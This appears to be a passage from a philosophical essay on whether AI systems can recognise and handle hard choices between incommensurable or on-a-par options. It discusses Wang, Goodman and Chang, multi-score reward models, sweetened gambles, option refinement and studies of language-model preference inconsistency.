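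Choice data have a similar weakness. Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference only by thinking it over. Researchers could let people label options "incommensurable", but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Leaving the labels to a few experts would be undemocratic.

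Wang concludes that behaviour alone cannot reveal incommensurability. That is true of a single choice, but several related choices can show more than Wang allows. People who don't know the word "incommensurability" can still take the small improvement test if they are free to answer "neither is better". The improved option could be a slightly cheaper version of the Lisbon option. The test would need the same check for missing information as the test for language models.

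Wang gives two reasons why it matters whether AI systems can recognise hard choices. First, if every expert in ethics were certain that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, a system with an exact weighting would conflict with all of their views. Second, he thinks we would distrust a person in the student's place who found the choice easy. But he concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices either. The problem becomes more serious as AI systems take on more general work with less supervision.

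### Is every optimiser blind to hard choices?

Wang's explanation is that AI agents are optimisers, and that the idea of an optimal option conflicts with incommensurability. For a system that ranks options by a single score, this conflict follows from the proof that no such score can fit the small improvement pattern.

Wang's conclusion does not follow for systems that keep several totals and report two options as unranked when the totals conflict. The group of reward models he proposes is one such system, so his argument shows a fault in how people usually build AI agents rather than a limit on what they could build.

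In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) makes the stronger claim that AI cannot resolve choices between options on a par. All machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces success to one number, and Goodman argues that one number cannot represent such options. But the number used in training measures how well the model fits its data, and it need not score the options. A network could learn to sort pairs into "better", "worse", "equal" and "unranked" by reducing a single measure of error. Training Pareto-embeddings likewise reduces one total penalty but gives each option several scores.

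It is harder to know whether a conflict between scores reflects a conflict between values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were subjective (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit) and two were factual (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

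Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, as if the model drew one at random before each choice. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight.

| Model | Runaway car | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
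| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |

City populations have a correct ranking, so producing several is a sign of confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. If a model's city rankings are this inconsistent, its conflicting moral rankings may also reflect confusion. Qwen 3.6 35B is a more interesting case because it had close to one ranking of cities but nearly three rankings of people to sacrifice. But Chawla and colleagues had no independent check on what the rankings represented, and the task did not include slightly improved versions of the options.

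### Resolving a choice and picking an option

On Wang's account, a system that recognises a hard choice could pick an option without resolving the choice. Resolving it means moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation. If the student decided to fight after long thought, he would have changed what he cared about and made himself a different person. If he went to England because of a coin toss, he would still have no preference.

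Wang's Resolution Problem is that no known AI system can revise its own aims in this way. Some systems adjust their reward functions, but only under rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build a system that could do more, because it might revise its aims away from ours and because people may want to make some trade-offs themselves. But he thinks that if an AI agent could ever be accountable for a hard decision, it would have to resolve the choice, because a random pick breaks the link between the agent's own state and its action.

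Goodman thinks people should not delegate such choices. His example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict. In general, an algorithm cannot be well calibrated for both sexes while also giving men and women the same average score among good candidates and among poor ones. Goodman infers that some definitions are on a par, that only a person can commit to one of them, and that delegating the choice is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

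The inference is hasty because the conflict shows only that the definitions are incompatible, and people can often rank incompatible things. One definition might be plainly better for hiring and another for bail. Even if the definitions are on a par, a machine could still pick one. It might be unable to commit to its choice, but Goodman needs a further argument that picking without commitment is always wrong.

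Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* takes a more moderate position, arguing that whether to delegate a decision to AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, rather than on how much is at stake or how personal the decision is.

### Bringing in a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang rejects a general ban on machines that make choices for people, partly because such machines already decide what news people read and who gets a mortgage. She proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices. According to Wang, Chang wants these machines to stop and wait for human input when they encounter a hard choice.

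Chang's reason is that options on a par need a different response from other difficult cases. If a person is uncertain which option is better, if the options are incomparable, or if a vague concept leaves the matter unsettled, how the options compare doesn't rule out tossing a coin. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, how they compare never makes a coin toss permissible, but a person can commit to one of them. Goodman explains that, on Chang's view, the student could put his will behind being a devoted son, and this commitment would give him a new reason to stay.

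A critic might ask why a reason that people can create at will should count for more than a coin toss. Chang answers that people shape their own lives through commitment. That seems right for the student but less so for a choice of holiday, and Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

Under the proposal, the machine must stop if the options are on a par, but may toss a coin if they are incomparable or if "better" is vague. The same scores can fit all three cases, so the designer has to decide what the scores stand for before the machine can determine whether to stop.

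Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, that is trying to put the idea into practice with simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would clarify what mattered most. The committee's answer would settle that case and help shape the algorithm for later ones. The team is also building a prototype app that takes people through the values in their own hard choices and asks what they could commit to.

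Letting the committee's answer shape the algorithm carries a risk. If the committee commits to teaching experience over research for one post, and the system turns this into a fixed weight, it will rank later candidates by that weight instead of flagging them. The system could avoid this by recording who made the commitment and for which case.

Another question is whose commitment should count. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies parity to groups with different interests and unequal power, and treats hard choices in AI design as political. For example, a hiring committee that commits to prioritising teaching experience does so on behalf of applicants who had no say in the decision.

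Wang's main objection is about time. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing them all to the driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. Chang says that how the options compare can't justify a coin toss, but mentions saving time as a different kind of reason for one. A car might therefore pick at random in an emergency, while a hiring system should wait.

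### Does picking bring back an exchange rate?

A system that can't postpone its decision could discard every option that is worse than another available option, then pick from the rest. Some people will suspect that this must involve a hidden trade-off, since the final choice favours one value over the other.

Whether it does depends on how the system chooses. Suppose again that staying scores 1 for France and 3 for the student's mother, that joining scores 1 for his mother, and that the weight on France can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows how often three rules choose joining as its score for France rises.

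| Rule | France score of 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the middle weight, 0.5 | Tie | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Draw a weight at random from the range | 50% | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| Toss a coin if the weights disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Using the middle weight makes the system rank options by a single score again. Its vectors and range of weights may represent the conflict well, but they no longer affect what it does. This fits Chang's complaint, in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par "is itself a kind of value distortion", and that this distortion becomes misalignment when machines act on it at scale.

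When the system decides by coin toss, a small improvement doesn't change how often it joins, so no exact exchange rate decides the choice within the hard range. A forced choice therefore need not turn a faithful representation into a trade-off, though a badly chosen tie-breaker will.

Tossing a coin has two problems. First, somebody has to group the options, and the grouping affects the result. If a menu lists 99 equally good ways of joining and one way of staying, a random pick from the list will almost always choose joining. Second, although a single toss favours neither value, the overall result of many tosses is predictable. A health service that tossed a coin between two allocation rules for each of a thousand livers would know roughly how many deaths to expect, and would have to defend that number.

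### Swaps that leave the agent worse off

Permitting either option can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose an agent is set to join the Free French with the shorter wait (A+), and someone offers to swap this for staying (B). Neither is better, so the agent may accept. For the same reason, it may then accept an offer to swap staying for joining with the longer wait (A), which is worse than the A+ it began with. Since it prefers A+ to A, it would pay a small fee to swap back, and the series could begin again.

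An agent with circular preferences has to make such trades because it strictly prefers each new option to the last. An agent with incommensurable options may make them but doesn't have to, so it can adopt a policy that avoids the loss. If it knows which offers are coming, it can compare where each plan ends and reject any that ends with A. If it doesn't, it can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse.

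The second policy makes the right choice depend on the past. An agent that gave up A+ for B must refuse to swap B for A, while an agent that had B all along may accept the swap, though both face the same two options. Some people will find that irrational, because the past doesn't change how A and B compare. A defender can reply that the policy is meant to prevent a loss over the whole series of choices, not to describe how A and B compare. In practice, the policy also needs a reliable record of past choices. A system that treats each request separately, or runs as many copies at once, could make every swap in the series without detecting the loss.

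Another policy is to swap only for something better. The agent would then keep A+ and refuse B. This policy needs no memory, and because "better" is transitive, the agent can never end up with something worse than it started with. But it favours whatever option the agent happens to have first. The student, for example, might stay at home only because he was living there when war broke out.

### Hare's sweetened gamble

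In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare raised a different puzzle, about incommensurable options and risk. In a version for the student, one sealed envelope contains an order to join and another contains an order to stay, with a fair coin toss determining which is which. The order in the left envelope comes with its small improvement, either the shorter wait or the extra money. Should he take the left envelope?

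He seems to have an obvious reason to take the left envelope, since each envelope is equally likely to contain each order and only the left one has an improvement. But he also knows that the left envelope holds either A+, with B in the right, or B+, with A in the right. He has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. So he knows he would stop preferring the left envelope as soon as he saw the contents.

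At a weight of 0.4, the weighted totals are 1.84 for A+ and 2.26 for B+, so the left envelope averages 2.05, compared with 2.00 for the right. At a weight of 0.6, the individual scores swap but the averages stay the same. A system that averages before comparing finds the left envelope better at every weight, while one that first compares the contents in each possible case finds neither envelope better.

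Hare favours taking the sweetened envelope, and the multi-utility theory of gambles gives the same answer. His opponents ask why the student should have a preference in ignorance that he would lose with full knowledge. One reply is that full knowledge would give him new conflicting reasons. While the envelopes are sealed, he has no more reason to connect France with one than with the other, so those reasons cancel and only the improvement is left. This seems the better view, though it means giving up the idea that he should always defer to what he would prefer if he knew more. The vectors and weights are the same on both views, so a designer has to specify separately whether the system averages or compares first, and this choice will matter often because nearly every real decision involves some risk.

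### Looking for a better option

Sometimes the best response to a hard choice is to look for another option. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models this mathematically, with an agent that divides a broad act, such as joining, into more specific versions.

Suppose joining scores 3 for France and 1 for the student's mother, while staying scores 1 and 3. He then discovers that joining is equally likely to mean secret work for the Free French near his mother's home, at (3.2, 3.1), or a long posting overseas, at (2.8, −1.1). The average is still (3, 1), but the work near home beats staying on both scores, so he can choose it without deciding how much France matters compared with his mother.

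London and Mohseni prove that refinement reveals such an option "with positive probability" under two main assumptions. The first is a reflection principle, under which the agent's present score for an act equals the average score it expects after looking more closely. The agent therefore can't expect joining as a whole to turn out better than it seems, and gains only by picking out the better versions. The second is that the agent's beliefs leave open a whole region of outcomes, not just isolated points, in which one version dominates all the other options.

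The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Once the agent's beliefs include such a region, it has a positive probability by definition. London and Mohseni call the condition mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no such version exists. But the theorem doesn't require the probability to be large, and one in a million would be enough. For the student, some version of joining would have to score at least two points above the present average for his mother. The condition fails for Sophie because the guard has made sure that no version of her choice saves both children.

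Searching also takes time. London and Mohseni show that an agent with a single utility should keep refining as long as the expected gain from the next step at least offsets what is lost by taking it, provided that these gains shrink towards zero. The student might have weeks to look for other ways to serve, but a car about to crash has no time to search.

A new option can resolve the choice without being best on every value. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, neither joining nor staying totals more than 2.2. A compromise at (2.5, 2.5) does less for France than joining and less for his mother than staying, but it totals 2.5 at every weight, so it beats both. A compromise at (2, 2) would beat neither and would only add a third option to a hard choice.

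Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two alternatives to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whom the original options ignored. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest. Human participants chose one of the alternatives about 60% of the time, whoever had written them. Fifteen language models chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. This gap suggests that a model may be a poor judge of another model's compromises, though part of it may arise because the two sets covered different dilemmas.

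In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred GPT-5's compromises to rival ones 58% of the time, and human-written compromises 29% of the time. For reframed options, the figures were 68% and 24%. On feasibility, GPT-5's reframed options won only 44% of comparisons, about the same as the human ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's won 59%. Evaluators judged all of these options as text, and nobody tried to carry them out. The student, for example, would need to know whether the Free French had work for him near his mother's home.
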